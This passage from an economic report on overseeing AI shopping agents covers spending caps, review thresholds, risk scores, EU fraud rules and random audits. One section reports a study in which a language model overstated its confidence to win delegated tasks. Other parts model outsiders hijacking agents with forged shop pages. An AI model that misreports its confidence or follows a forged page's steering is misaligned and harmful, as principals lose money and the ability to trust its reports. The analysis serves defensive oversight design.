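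False alarms matter a lot when a check blocks purchases by itself. Hossain and colleagues built a check that detected 89.2% of violations, about the same as Anthropic's, but it flagged or could not decide on 5.8% of legitimate actions. With the running example's margin, blocking everything it flagged or could not decide on would pay only if p exceeded about 0.8%, compared with about 0.06% at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the undecided cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

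Nobody has published comparable catch rates for automated checks on purchases, and purchases may be harder to check than code in one respect. A check that never reads the seller's page cannot be misled by a forged one, but it is also unlikely to detect the forgery. If the agent buys the right shoes at the right price from a fake shop, the payment matches the instruction exactly. Detecting the fraud would require outside evidence about the seller, such as the age of its website or its record of disputes.

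## Setting the spending cap below which an agent need not ask

The break-even rule takes the agent's purchases as given and identifies the ones a person should review. But a spending cap can also change what the agent buys. An agent that would otherwise buy a $1,000 laptop may choose a $900 one if $900 is the most it can spend without asking. The principal has to account for this when setting the cap. Economists have a theory of how to do so, which they developed mostly for managers and employees.

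### Choosing what to permit

Delegation theory studies a principal who relies on an agent that knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot fix this difference with bonuses and can only decide which choices to permit, and the agent then picks its favorite among them. A spending cap is a simple example of such a restriction, since it permits every amount up to a limit. Bengt Holmström introduced the problem in 1977 and wrote about it in *On The Theory of Delegation*.

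Requiring approval for every purchase may give the principal less control than it seems to. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where they distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who knows little about a decision usually does best to accept the agent's proposal, because an uninformed choice could be worse. Suppose the principal knows enough to choose in 20% of purchases, and the agent finds a suitable product in 90%. The agent's choice then goes through in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, even though the principal has the final say on every purchase.

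In Aghion and Tirole's model, employees also put less effort into finding good projects if they expect the boss to overrule them. Software probably does not reduce its effort for this reason, so that argument for delegating is weaker here. Aghion and Tirole advise the principal to keep decisions that matter a lot or that the principal already understands well, and this advice applies better to software agents.

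### Why the best cap is $900

Suppose the right amount to spend on a purchase is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the right amount but always wants to spend $100 more. An error of $100 costs the principal $10, and the loss grows with the square of the error, so an error of $200 costs $40. Overspending by $100 costs only $10 because the extra money still buys something, such as a better screen than the principal needed.

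Let C be the cap. It binds, meaning that it holds the agent's spending down, when the right spend is above C − 100. The agent then spends exactly C. Raising the cap by a dollar adds a dollar to each of those purchases, which helps if the right spend is above C and hurts if it is below. With squared losses, the two effects balance when C equals the average right spend among the purchases where the cap binds. Those right spends run evenly from C − 100 to 1,000, so

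C = (C − 100 + 1,000) / 2

C = 900

A $900 cap limits spending when the right amount is between $800 and $1,000, a range whose average is also $900. The cap therefore blocks some purchases that should cost $950 to reduce spending on others that should cost $820.

A more biased agent should get a lower cap, as Ball and Gao (2023) show in *Benefiting from Bias* for a wider class of cases. Here the cap falls by a dollar for each extra dollar the agent wants to overspend. Once the agent wants to overspend by $500, the cap is $500 and always binds, so the agent has no real choice.

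### Asking for advice instead

The principal could also ask the agent how much to spend and then decide. But the agent will exaggerate, and the principal will discount what it says. In this example, the agent can credibly report only whether the right spend is above or below $300, and the principal responds by spending $650 or $150, respectively. When the right spend is exactly $300, the agent wants to spend $400, which is equally far from both amounts, so it has no reason to lie.

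| Arrangement | Average loss per purchase |
|---|---|
| Always spend $500 | $83.33 |
| Ask the agent, then decide | $30.83 |
| Let the agent decide | $10.00 |
| Let the agent decide, up to $900 | $8.67 |

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Wouter Dessein compared taking an agent's advice with delegating the decision and found that delegation is better for many distributions of the right decision. He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that advice is better than delegation when the principal can limit how precisely the agent knows the right decision.

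Delegation works only if the principal keeps the promise not to overrule purchases under the cap. When the agent spends $700, the principal can work out that $600 was right and may be tempted to cut the purchase back. An agent that expected this would exaggerate, and the principal would again be making the decisions with the agent only advising. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) finds that a principal who cannot commit strongly enough should instead offer a short menu of fixed amounts. A signed mandate with a limit enforced by code makes the promise easier to keep.

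### When a simple cap is the best rule

The principal could permit a more complicated set of amounts, such as anything under $200 or exactly $600. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single unbroken range is best when the principal's and agent's preferences are close enough. Their 2004 paper gives a test for an agent that always overspends by b. Let F(θ) be the share of purchases for which the right amount to spend is at most θ, and f(θ) the density at θ. A cap is best if F(θ) + b·f(θ) rises with θ throughout, and the agent should have no discretion if it falls throughout.

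The even spread in the example always passes this test, but small purchases are usually more common than large ones. Suppose the frequency of purchases falls exponentially with the amount, on a scale of $200. A cap is still best for the agent that overspends by $100, but it drops to about $849. If the scale is only $80, the agent's bias is large compared with the differences between purchases, so the principal should spend about $80 every time, for an average loss of $6.40 instead of $10.

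These results assume that the agent already knows the right spend. If it has to search to find out, Ball and Gao find that the principal may also want to forbid a range of intermediate amounts. In the example, an agent that had learned nothing would spend $600, so banning amounts near $600 gives the agent more reason to search. For a shopping agent, it would be simpler to require a record of the offers it compared.

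### Letting the agent pay to ask for more

Suppose the agent can now ask to spend more than the cap. The principal must have each request reviewed, and the reviewer always finds and approves the right amount, which is $100 less than the agent wants. The agent therefore asks only when the cap is more than $100 below what it wants, which happens when the right amount is above the cap.

The best cap then depends on the price of a review and on the agent's bias. Suppose first that the agent wants to spend 10% more than is right, instead of a fixed $100. The cap binds without prompting a request when the right spend is between C/1.1 and C, a range C/11 wide. If k is the price of a review in dollars, the savings on reviews from a slightly higher cap balance the extra overspending when

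(C / 11)² = 1,000·k

C = 11·√(1,000·k)

With the fixed $100 overspend, the same reasoning gives a cap of C = √(1,000·k), where k is the price of a review, as long as requests are worth allowing. Quadrupling the price of a review therefore doubles the cap. The formula contains 1,000 because a $100 error costs $10.

| Price of a review | Best cap, agent overspends by 10% | Best cap, agent overspends by $100 |
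|---|---|---|
| $1 | $348 | $32 |
| $2 | $492 | $45 |
| $4 | $696 | $63 |
| $8 | $917, no requests | $89 |
| $16 | $917, no requests | $900, no requests |

The last column jumps because a fixed overspend costs the principal $10 whether the purchase is small or large. Review is therefore worth buying for nearly every purchase or for none, and the switch comes when a review costs about $9.26. With a 10% overspend, the switch comes at about $4.61. *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) similarly concludes that firms delegate more when proposals cost more to investigate.

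The agent in this model asks too often, because it requests a $2 review even when the right spend is only $1 above the cap. A charge for asking would discourage such requests. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) shows that it can be worth making an employee do pointless paperwork before choosing certain actions. Paperwork may not deter software, so the charge should probably come out of the agent's budget.

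### When the agent proposes and the principal inspects

An agent also has to choose between products, and price alone does not show which is best. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta et al., 2025) studies a principal who can learn a product's value only by paying to inspect it. The agent can see every value, but it has its own preferences and may lie. Before hearing from the agent, the principal commits to a plan for which products to inspect and when to buy, depending on the agent's message.

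Under one simple plan, the agent proposes a single product, and the principal inspects it and buys it only if its value, minus the cost of inspection, reaches a threshold set in advance. This works well when good products are rare. If only one laptop in fifty is good, a principal searching alone might inspect dozens, but an agent that gains nothing without a sale has to propose the good one. When inspection is very expensive, the principal may do better to ignore the agent and buy the product with the highest expected value without inspecting it.

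Either plan alone can do arbitrarily badly. But if consulting the agent is free, a principal who picks whichever of the two is expected to earn more gets at least a third of what the best possible plan would earn. If every inspection costs the same, a simple plan can guarantee half.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues give an example that comes close to the one-third limit. Two products each have a small chance, say 1%, of being worth $100, and cost nothing to inspect. A third is certainly worth $1 but costs $1 to inspect. Checking the first two and falling back on the third earns $2.97 on average. The simple rule results in a certain dollar, because it compares that dollar with a guaranteed 99.5 cents from the agent's proposal.

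### When an outsider chooses the bias

An employee who prefers big budgets this year will probably prefer them next year, so a firm can learn the bias and set a cap to match. But an agent may have no tendency to overspend until an outsider manipulates it, and the outsider then decides how much it spends and on what.

Suppose an outsider takes over a share p of purchases in the $900 example and makes the agent spend the whole cap at a fake shop. With r as the unrecovered share, each extra dollar of cap now adds p·r to the average loss, and the condition for the best cap becomes

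(1,000 − C)² = 100² + 1,000²·p·r / (1 − p)

If r is 80%, the best cap falls from $900 to about $866 when p is 1%, and to about $814 when p is 3%. A higher cap may also attract more attacks, whereas it does not make an employee more biased. If p is 1% at a cap of $900 and changes in proportion to the cap, the best cap is about $842.

Even a well-aligned agent needs restriction here, because it could be as easy to deceive as any other. An agent with no bias would get a cap of $1,000 in the original example, but at a 1% takeover rate its cap should be about $910. Dessein's case against a veto also becomes much weaker, because it depends on the agent being well informed, and an agent that has read a forged page may be sincere but wrong.

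A cap enforced by code still limits what the outsider can take, whatever the agent believes. Inspecting the agent's proposals still gives partial protection. Hajiaghayi and colleagues designed their rule to work even with the worst set of preferences an agent could have, and an accurate inspector will still refuse a worthless product. But their guarantee assumes that the agent would rather propose an acceptable product than lose the sale. A hijacked agent might keep proposing the forger's product, and the principal would pay for inspections and buy nothing. Inspectors are also far from perfect, as the evidence on human reviewers shows.

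### Raising the cap as the agent proves itself

A cautious principal might start with a low cap and raise it as good purchases accumulate. However, the record can reflect a reviewer's corrections as well as the agent's own choices, a problem that *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls masking. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's own work scores 67%, but a reviewer fixes 70% of the errors, so the finished work scores 90%. A principal who raised the cap because of the 90% would be sending more purchases through without the reviewer who helped produce that score. The cap should depend on how many of the agent's choices were good before anyone corrected them.

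Old evidence should also count for less. The agent in that example actually succeeds 80% of the time. Its score is lower because Azevedo lets past results fade and gives no credit where evidence is missing. If results arrive at rate η and fade at rate δ, the score settles at

score = η·(true success rate) / (η + δ)

With η = 10 and δ = 2, the result is 10 × 0.80 / 12, or 67%. The figures are invented, but the principle seems right for shopping agents, because a new version of the model, or a new trick that works on it, can make last year's record nearly useless.

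A useful record also takes a long time to build. In the running example, review is never worthwhile if the manipulation rate is below 0.82%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a principal needs about 364 consecutive, carefully audited purchases with no manipulation. That would take a year for a household whose agent buys one thing a day, and a year of $20 purchases is weak evidence about what happens at $900. It is safer to raise the cap in small steps and give most weight to purchases near the current limit.

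### Agents that overstate their confidence

Letting the agent spend more when it says it is confident would be quicker, but *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows that relying on such reports can go wrong when the agent earns a fee for each task it receives. In the paper's model, the agent privately knows whether it will probably succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user then either delegates the task or does it themselves, and learns how well the agent performs only by delegating.

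Honest reporting cannot last in this game. If users believed that every agent was honest, they would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by failure. Agents could then overstate their confidence without penalty, and they would start doing it.

Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it would probably complete. They calculate that this behavior would destroy 68% of what users could gain from delegating to an honest agent. 71% of that loss would remain even if users knew exactly how the model exaggerated, because its reports no longer contain the information they need.

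The model also exaggerated its confidence on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside.

A low-confidence report is still useful. If half of all tasks are hard, the 56% and 98% figures imply that about 96% of low-confidence reports come from hard tasks, compared with about 36% of high-confidence reports. A principal could therefore send a purchase to review when the agent reports low confidence, without raising the cap when it reports high confidence. Some shopping agents earn no fee for being used, and they may exaggerate their confidence less. But an agent fooled by a forged page can report high confidence without exaggerating.

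### Caps per purchase, day, merchant and category

The $900 cap limits each purchase but not their total, so the principal usually needs other caps as well.

| Cap | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | The loss from one payment | Many bad payments, or one large purchase split into several |
| Per day | The total loss before someone checks | One bad purchase uses the whole allowance |
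| Per merchant | The loss to one fake shop or overpriced vendor | A dishonest seller trades under several names |
| Per category | Spending on risky goods, such as gift cards | A seller mislabels the goods |

Malenko (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, gives a reason to combine the first two. He studies a division manager who likes to spend and a headquarters that can audit projects at a cost. Under certain conditions, the best system combines a threshold on project size with a spending account that headquarters refills over time. In an earlier version, *Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (2011), the manager decides on every project below the threshold and pays for it from the account. Because money spent now is unavailable later, even a manager who likes to spend has a reason to wait for better projects.

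If unspent funds accumulate in an agent's account, an outsider who takes control of it can steal more. An agent that receives $200 a day and spends nothing for a month has a balance of about $6,000, which a thief could empty in seven payments without asking for approval if the cap is $900 per payment. The principal should therefore limit the balance as well as the daily amount.

A merchant cap is probably the best protection against a single dishonest seller. A monthly cap of 200,000 rupees per merchant would have stopped the procurement agent described earlier after four orders, if each was for the full 50,000 rupees. AP2 has no merchant cap, but a principal could get the same effect by signing a separate open mandate, with its own total budget, for each merchant.

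If a firm runs many copies of an agent, the merchant cap should cover all of them together. If the 200 copies in the earlier example had all bought from the same fake shop, a shared cap of $5,000 per merchant would have cut the firm's loss from $160,000 to $4,000.

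## Using risk scores to choose what people review

A spending cap treats purchases of the same amount alike, although a $200 order from a week-old website is much riskier than a $200 order from an airline the principal has used for years. A risk score can distinguish between them. In the running example, reviewing every $200 purchase loses money because only 1% of them are manipulated. But if a score flags a tenth of these purchases, and 6% of the flagged purchases are manipulated, reviewing a flagged purchase gains about $3 on average. The agent can complete the rest without review.

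### Accept, review or reject

Online merchants have long used fraud scores to decide which card orders need human review. Their software accepts orders with low scores, rejects those with high scores and sends the rest to a person. The general method for setting the two cut-offs is cost-sensitive classification, which picks the option with the lowest expected cost for each order. Knowing whether fraud is more likely than not is not enough, because accepting a fraudulent order and refusing a good one rarely cost the same.

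For an agent's purchase, the lower cut-off comes from the break-even rule. Review is better than acceptance when

p·d·r·V > c + (1 − p)·m·k·V

The principal now knows the amount V and gets p from the score, so the rule has to be solved for p. Dividing by V and collecting the terms in p gives

p·(d·r + m·k) > c/V + m·k

p* = (c/V + m·k) / (d·r + m·k)

The upper cut-off compares review with outright rejection. A rejected purchase earns and loses nothing, so the principal should reject without review when a reviewed purchase would be worth less than zero on average. That happens when p is above

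((1 − k)·m − c/V) / ((1 − d)·r + (1 − k)·m)

With the running example's figures, the cut-offs are:

| Purchase amount | Review if p is above | Reject if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| $200 | 2.9% | 20.7% |
| $2,000 | 1.0% | 22.8% |

Rejecting a $200 purchase can make sense even when it has a 79% chance of being good, because a good purchase gains the principal only $20, a bad one loses $160, and the reviewer would miss 40% of the bad ones.

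Below about $40, the two cut-offs meet at 11.1% and human review is never worthwhile, so the software should accept anything below 11.1% and reject anything above it. If the agent can easily buy the same product from another seller, rejection costs less than this calculation assumes, and the upper cut-off should be lower at every amount.

### Scores that are not probabilities

These cut-offs work only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the purchases scored at 3% are manipulated. A score can rank purchases by risk accurately without being calibrated.

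One common cause is the training data. Manipulated purchases are rare, so a developer may train the model on a sample that contains far more of them than real life does. Suppose half of the training purchases are manipulated, but only 1% of real ones are. The real odds of manipulation are then 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the principal has to divide the odds implied by the score by 99:

true odds = (score / (1 − score)) / 99

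A score of 50% then means a 1% chance of manipulation, and a score of 75% means 2.9%. A principal who took the raw score literally would reject a $200 purchase scored at 30%, although its true chance of manipulation is 0.43%. That mistake would cost about $19 on average.

The correction assumes that the training sample is otherwise typical of the purchases the agent makes. A more direct check is to group past purchases by score and count how many in each group were manipulated. Dispute records are a poor basis for that count because they miss most steering, so a score calibrated on them estimates only the probability of a theft that someone noticed.

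### What merchants' reviewers decline

The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* surveyed 1,278 merchants in 37 countries in late 2025, and its figures are the merchants' own estimates. On average, people screened 21% of orders, down from 25% in 2024, while software screened 54%, up from 51%. Reviewers declined 18% of the orders they screened. Merchants rejected 5.2% of all orders on suspicion of fraud, and 3.5% of the orders they accepted turned out to be fraudulent.

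The 18% is not a catch rate. It is the share of reviewed orders that people declined, and it mixes bad orders they caught with good orders they refused. If s is the share of reviewed orders that are bad, the share declined is

s·d + (1 − s)·f

Two very different reviewers can both decline 18%:

| | Bad orders in the queue | Bad orders caught | Good orders refused | All orders declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
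| Careful reviewer | 20% | 82% | 2% | 18% |
| Poor reviewer | 5% | 30% | 17.4% | 18% |

A merchant has to find out which declined orders were good, but this is difficult because an order that never went through cannot lead to a complaint from the cardholder.

About 65% of merchants report a false positive rate, the share of legitimate orders treated as fraud, between 2% and 10%, but they may not all have measured the same thing. A merchant with the average rejection rate of 5.2% cannot be wrongly rejecting 10% of its orders, so the higher answers must come from merchants that reject more than average or that count false positives as a share of rejections. The difference matters for p*. If f were 10% instead of 2% in the running example, review would never be worthwhile below a manipulation rate of 2.4%, up from 0.82%.

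Better results don't seem to come from reviewing more orders. The 69 members of the Merchant Risk Council in the survey had people screen 8% of orders, and their reviewers declined 22% of those. Large merchants outside the council had people screen 22% of orders and declined 17% of those. Members reported a fraud rate of 0.3% among accepted orders, compared with 4.0% for the large non-members. These figures are consistent with better risk scores sending people fewer but riskier orders. But members also sell different goods and are more often North American, so the survey can't show how much of the gap comes from scoring.

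### Europe's exemption for low-risk payments

Under European law, whether a buyer must prove their identity can depend on the payment's risk. Online payments generally require strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs, such as a fingerprint and possession of a phone. Regulation 2018/389 lets a payment provider skip this for a remote payment it judges to be low-risk. Providers with lower fraud rates may exempt larger payments.

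| Largest exempt payment | Highest fraud rate allowed for cards | Highest fraud rate allowed for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.010% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Like p*, the permitted card fraud rate falls as the payment amount rises. Multiplying the rate by the amount gives an expected fraud loss of 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. The first two tiers allow about the same expected loss per payment, and the third is much stricter.

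A provider's average is a poor guide to the risk of any one payment, so the regulation also requires a score for each transaction. The provider must combine the customer's past spending, their payment history and, if the provider supplies the device or software, the locations of payer and payee. It cannot use the exemption if its real-time analysis finds a warning sign, such as malware or a known fraud scenario.

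The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, measured over 90 days. It includes payments that the provider authenticated, and fraud still counts if customers later recovered the money. A provider that exceeds the limit must tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it loses the exemption for that tier until its rate has been within the limit for a quarter. A human review threshold could use a similar rule that automatically lowers the agent's cap when audits find too many bad purchases.

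A separate exemption covers payments of up to €30, but only while the buyer's earlier payments since the last authentication stay within a limit of either €100 in total or five in a row. Beyond that limit, the provider must authenticate the buyer again. Like a daily spending cap, the limit reduces what a thief can gain by splitting a large payment.

The EU is replacing the law behind these rules with a new directive, PSD3, and a directly binding regulation, the PSR. The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its position on both by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026. Parliament still had to vote, and the chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without changes (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the new regulation will apply 21 months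 after the directive enters into force. The current rules will therefore probably last until at least autumn 2028.

### Fraud with and without authentication

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, provides some evidence of how well these rules work. For card payments within the European Economic Area in 2024, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of payments that providers chose to authenticate.

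The exemption for low-risk payments covered about 29% of remote card payments without strong authentication. Fraud on these exempt payments was 0.09% of their value in the first half of 2024 and 0.08% in the second, close to the 0.091% for all remote card payments. Providers seem to have picked payments safe enough to roughly make up for the missing authentication. If the risk scores had been uninformative, the exempt payments would probably have had noticeably more fraud than average.

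Merchant-initiated payments are a closer comparison for an agent that buys while its principal is away. The customer authenticates once, when agreeing to a mandate, and the merchant charges the card later without asking again. Fraud on these payments was higher, at 0.15% of value in the first half of 2024 and 0.12% in the second. An agent's open mandate leaves the same gap between consent and payment, and the agent also chooses what to buy in that time.

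All these rates are far below the 3.5% of accepted orders that merchants called fraudulent. The rate for remote card payments was 0.068% when measured by number of payments, as the merchants' figure is, or about a fiftieth as high. Merchants probably count refund abuse and other misconduct by customers, which banks do not record as payment fraud. Neither figure can be used as an estimate of p, because neither measures how often a seller deceives a buyer's agent.

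Authentication does little when the fraudster persuades the real customer to pay. Such manipulation of the payer rose from 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Total credit-transfer fraud grew by 24%, to €2.5 billion. Manipulation accounts for all of that growth, since the other kinds together fell slightly. For remote card payments, manipulation of the payer was only about 9% of fraud. EBA (2025) concludes that manipulation will require new kinds of protection. An agent deceived by a forged page is in much the same position as these customers.

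The cut-off also depends on the payment method. Customers bore about 85% of losses from credit-transfer fraud and 38% of losses from card fraud. With these shares as rough values for r, reviewing a $200 purchase would save more than it costs when the manipulation rate is above about 2.7% for a transfer or 6.0% for a card.

### Fraud signals that disappear when software buys

Many of the signals in today's risk scores describe a person using their own device. They become weaker when an agent buys from a remote server, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

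| Signal | What an agent probably does to it |
|---|---|
| Device | Many customers' purchases come from the same kind of cloud browser |
| Location of the buyer | The merchant sees a data center instead of the buyer's home |
| Typing, mouse movements and hesitation | These disappear or look the same for every customer |
| Time of day and range of shops | Purchases at 3 a.m. from unfamiliar sellers become normal |
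| The seller's location and record | No change |

Device and location signals remain available when an agent runs in the principal's own browser. A wallet still receives some of them if the principal approves each purchase on a phone, even when the merchant sees only a server. The most signals are lost when the agent buys alone, which is also when the score has to replace a person's approval.

Fraud systems may raise false alarms when someone first hands their shopping to an agent, because the device, location and timing all change at once, much as they would if a thief had taken over the account. This may be one reason OpenAI warns that fraud systems could decline legitimate agent purchases. In late 2025, only 19% of merchants told the Merchant Risk Council that they had a plan and systems in place to accept agents' payments, though another 63% were exploring or building them.

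However, the lost signals mostly help to catch thieves who use someone else's card, and were never much use against manipulation, where the customer's own agent pays with the customer's own card. A score for manipulated purchases needs information about the seller and the offer, such as the age of the website, the price elsewhere and any difference between the basket and the original request. The mandate and the agent's record of the pages it read provide some of this. The scorer should get the website's age and competitors' prices from independent sources, since a seller who has deceived the agent may also have influenced its record.

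### Sending people the cases where they add most

Review helps only if the reviewer can spot the problem, so a high score alone does not make a purchase worth reviewing. The next table compares four purchases. The 15% catch rate is for a manipulation that the approval screen does not reveal, and the other figures come from the running example.

| Purchase | Risk score | Catch rate | Net value of review |
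|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 2% | 60% | $9.44 |
| $500, visible problem | 5% | 60% | $8.12 |
| $60 | 10% | 60% | $0.67 |
| $500, hidden problem | 5% | 15% | −$0.88 |

Reviewing these purchases from the highest risk score down would put the $60 purchase first and the most valuable one last. If reviewers don't have time for every purchase worth reviewing, the principal should rank purchases by net value per minute of review. An automated check of the seller should handle the hidden problem instead.

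The same reasoning applies within a single case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask which parts of a case a person should assess after an AI has assessed all of them. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking a person about one part is

β² × (variation in the person's judgment that the AI's assessments do not explain)

where β measures how strongly that unexplained judgment predicts the final outcome. An AI that is consistently too generous may need no human help, because a fixed correction removes the bias. Human help is worth more when people see differences between cases that the AI misses, and those differences affect the outcome.

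Suppose an approval screen can ask the principal one question about a pair of shoes. These figures are again illustrative.

| Question | β | Unexplained variation | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price within budget? | 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Do you recognize this seller? | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Do you like the color of the laces? | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The question about the seller is the best one to ask because it is fairly important and the AI is fairly unsure of the answer. Choosing by importance alone would pick the question about price, which the AI can already answer, while choosing by uncertainty alone would pick the one about the laces, which matters less.

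Tan and colleagues tested their method on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided peer review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict each paper's average score from reviewers. When they combined the AI's assessments with human judgments on three aspects, the average error was within 0.013 points of what they got with human judgments on all ten. Choosing aspects by importance alone, or by how much the AI and the reviewers disagreed, did substantially worse.

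A language model inferred the human judgments from existing reviews, and Tan and colleagues expect that this makes their error figures look better than they would be in practice. The method chose the same three aspects for every paper. If the same is true of purchases, a wallet could get most of the benefit from a short, fixed list of questions for each type of purchase.

### An AI that investigates before anyone decides

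An AI can also do some of the reviewer's work. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Meta uses to investigate whether someone has hijacked a business's advertising account. It follows a checklist written by experts and gathers evidence such as the age of a linked website, the account's payment patterns and changes in its advertising. Across 330 reviews, it averaged 175 seconds per case.

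That is only slightly faster than the three minutes and twenty seconds in the running example, but the AI can work at night and handle many cases at once. If offers lapse at 0.2 per hour, as in the earlier queue, about 1% would lapse during the AI's review.

The AI was better at finding evidence than at judging it. On 397 hard cases that experts had also judged, it caught 92% of the hijacked accounts, but only a quarter of the accounts it flagged were hijacked. Most of its false alarms involved legitimate businesses that had changed their content, language or target countries. Palma and colleagues therefore gave the final decision to a separate program, which takes 21 milliseconds to apply rules learned from past cases and estimate a probability.

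The last column below applies these results to the running example, using a deal-loss rate of 1% for the AI and 2% for people. It ignores the cost of the reviewer's time.

| Who decides | Hijacked accounts caught | Legitimate accounts flagged | Review pays if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 92% | 40% | 5.2% |
| The AI gathers evidence and a program decides | 66% | 12% | 2.3% |
| Trained human reviewers | 52% | 7% | 2.1% |

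The AI caught the most hijacked accounts but is the hardest of the three to justify, because it would also refuse so many good purchases. The program and the human reviewers are nearly equal, and Palma and colleagues found no significant difference in their overall accuracy. The program is probably the better choice for routine cases, since it costs less and isn't affected by fatigue. Results could be quite different for shopping agents, because a hijacked advertising account has a long history to examine, while a new shop may have almost none.

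These results also show why a verdict needs recalibrating when the mix of cases changes. In another sample, where about 70% of the accounts were hijacked, 81% of the AI's flags were correct. In the hard cases, where roughly one in seven was hijacked, 25% were correct. Testing a wallet's AI on a collection of known scams would produce something like the first figure, but there could be far more false alarms among real purchases.

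Meta's system now decides routine cases without human review. People still review some accounts that Meta manages closely, where a false alarm would do the most damage. A purchasing system could similarly send a person the flagged purchases where a mistaken refusal would do the most harm, such as the last available flight before a wedding.

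## Random checks against manipulators who learn the threshold

A dishonest seller who knows that people review only purchases of $50 or more can avoid review by charging $49. Risk scores have a similar weakness, since a forger who learns that new websites attract attention can buy an old one. The break-even rule doesn't account for these responses because it takes the manipulation rate p as given.

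### Why manipulation gathers below a fixed threshold

Suppose an agent is looking for shoes under $100, and a person reviews every purchase of $50 or more. If a forger lists fake shoes at $99 and the reviewer stops 60% of the sales, the forger gets an average of $39.60 per attempt. At $49, the forger gets paid every time. A price over the threshold would earn the forger more only above about $122, because 40% of that is $49.

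The threshold still cuts the forger's take from $99 to $49. But reviewers will find little wrong with purchases just above $50, so a principal who looks only at reviewed purchases may conclude that manipulation is rare.

Tax authorities face the same problem in reverse, because taxpayers gain by reporting too little. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance* (1986) describes a tax office that audits everyone who reports income below a cutoff and nobody above it. People with high incomes can safely underreport down to the cutoff, while people with incomes below it have to tell the truth, so the office audits only people who have no reason to lie.

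Even so, the economists Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde found that a cutoff raises more revenue at less cost than auditing people at random regardless of what they report, because the cutoff prevents the biggest lies. Later work found that combining the two is even better, by auditing at random with a probability that depends on the report.

### From certain checks to random ones

The theory of optimal auditing grew out of work on loans and insurance. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asked why so many loans require a fixed repayment instead of a share of the borrower's profits. In his model, only the borrower knows how much a project earned, unless someone pays to verify it. Without verification, the repayment has to be a fixed amount, because if it depended on reported earnings, the borrower would always report whatever led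 to the smallest payment. A borrower will ask for verification only if it lowers the total payment, including the cost of verifying.

Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract calls for verification only when earnings are low. Ordinary debt works roughly like this, since nobody inspects the borrower's accounts until the borrower defaults. So does insurance with a deductible, where the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim.

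Under this contract, some cases are always checked and others never are, as with a fixed review threshold. But Townsend also showed that random checks can do better. Suppose a borrower owes $100 after a good year and $20 after a bad one, so that lying about a good year saves $80. If a check would leave a lying borrower $320 worse off than an honest one, checking a fifth of the bad-year claims at random is enough. The liar saves $80 four times out of five and loses $320 the fifth time, so on average lying gains nothing. Checking every claim would cost five times as much and wouldn't make borrowers any more honest.

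Border and Sobel's *Samurai Accountant* (1987) works out the best scheme for a principal who can set both the payments and the audit probabilities. The principal generally audits at random, with a probability that falls as reported wealth rises, and gives rebates after an audit to people who told the truth, according to Caltech's account. Border doubted that lawmakers would agree to reward some honest taxpayers at random. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found in 1989 that random audits, with rewards for those found to be honest, are optimal under very general conditions.

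For purchases, the probability of a check should rise with the amount, because a manipulator gains more from a larger payment. A principal with few reviewers may still want a cutoff. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who divides money among several people but can audit only some of them. The best rule combines a cutoff with targeted random audits and adjusts the amounts granted to keep people honest.

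### The check rate that deters

Let g be what a manipulator gains from a successful attempt, a the cost of making one, and F the penalty if caught. If the principal checks a share x of purchases and a check catches manipulation with probability d, the average profit from an attempt is

(1 − x·d)·g − x·d·F − a

The attempt stops being profitable when

x ≥ (g − a) / (d·(g + F))

In the example of the $49 fake shoes, each attempt costs the forger $1 and a reviewer catches 60% of the fakes they check. If the penalty F is zero, the formula gives a check rate of 163%, so no possible rate deters the forger. Even if a person reviews every purchase, the forger takes in an average of $19.60 on each $1 attempt. If F is $200, checking about 32% of purchases is enough. The penalty must be at least $31 to deter the forger, and at $31 the principal would have to check every purchase.

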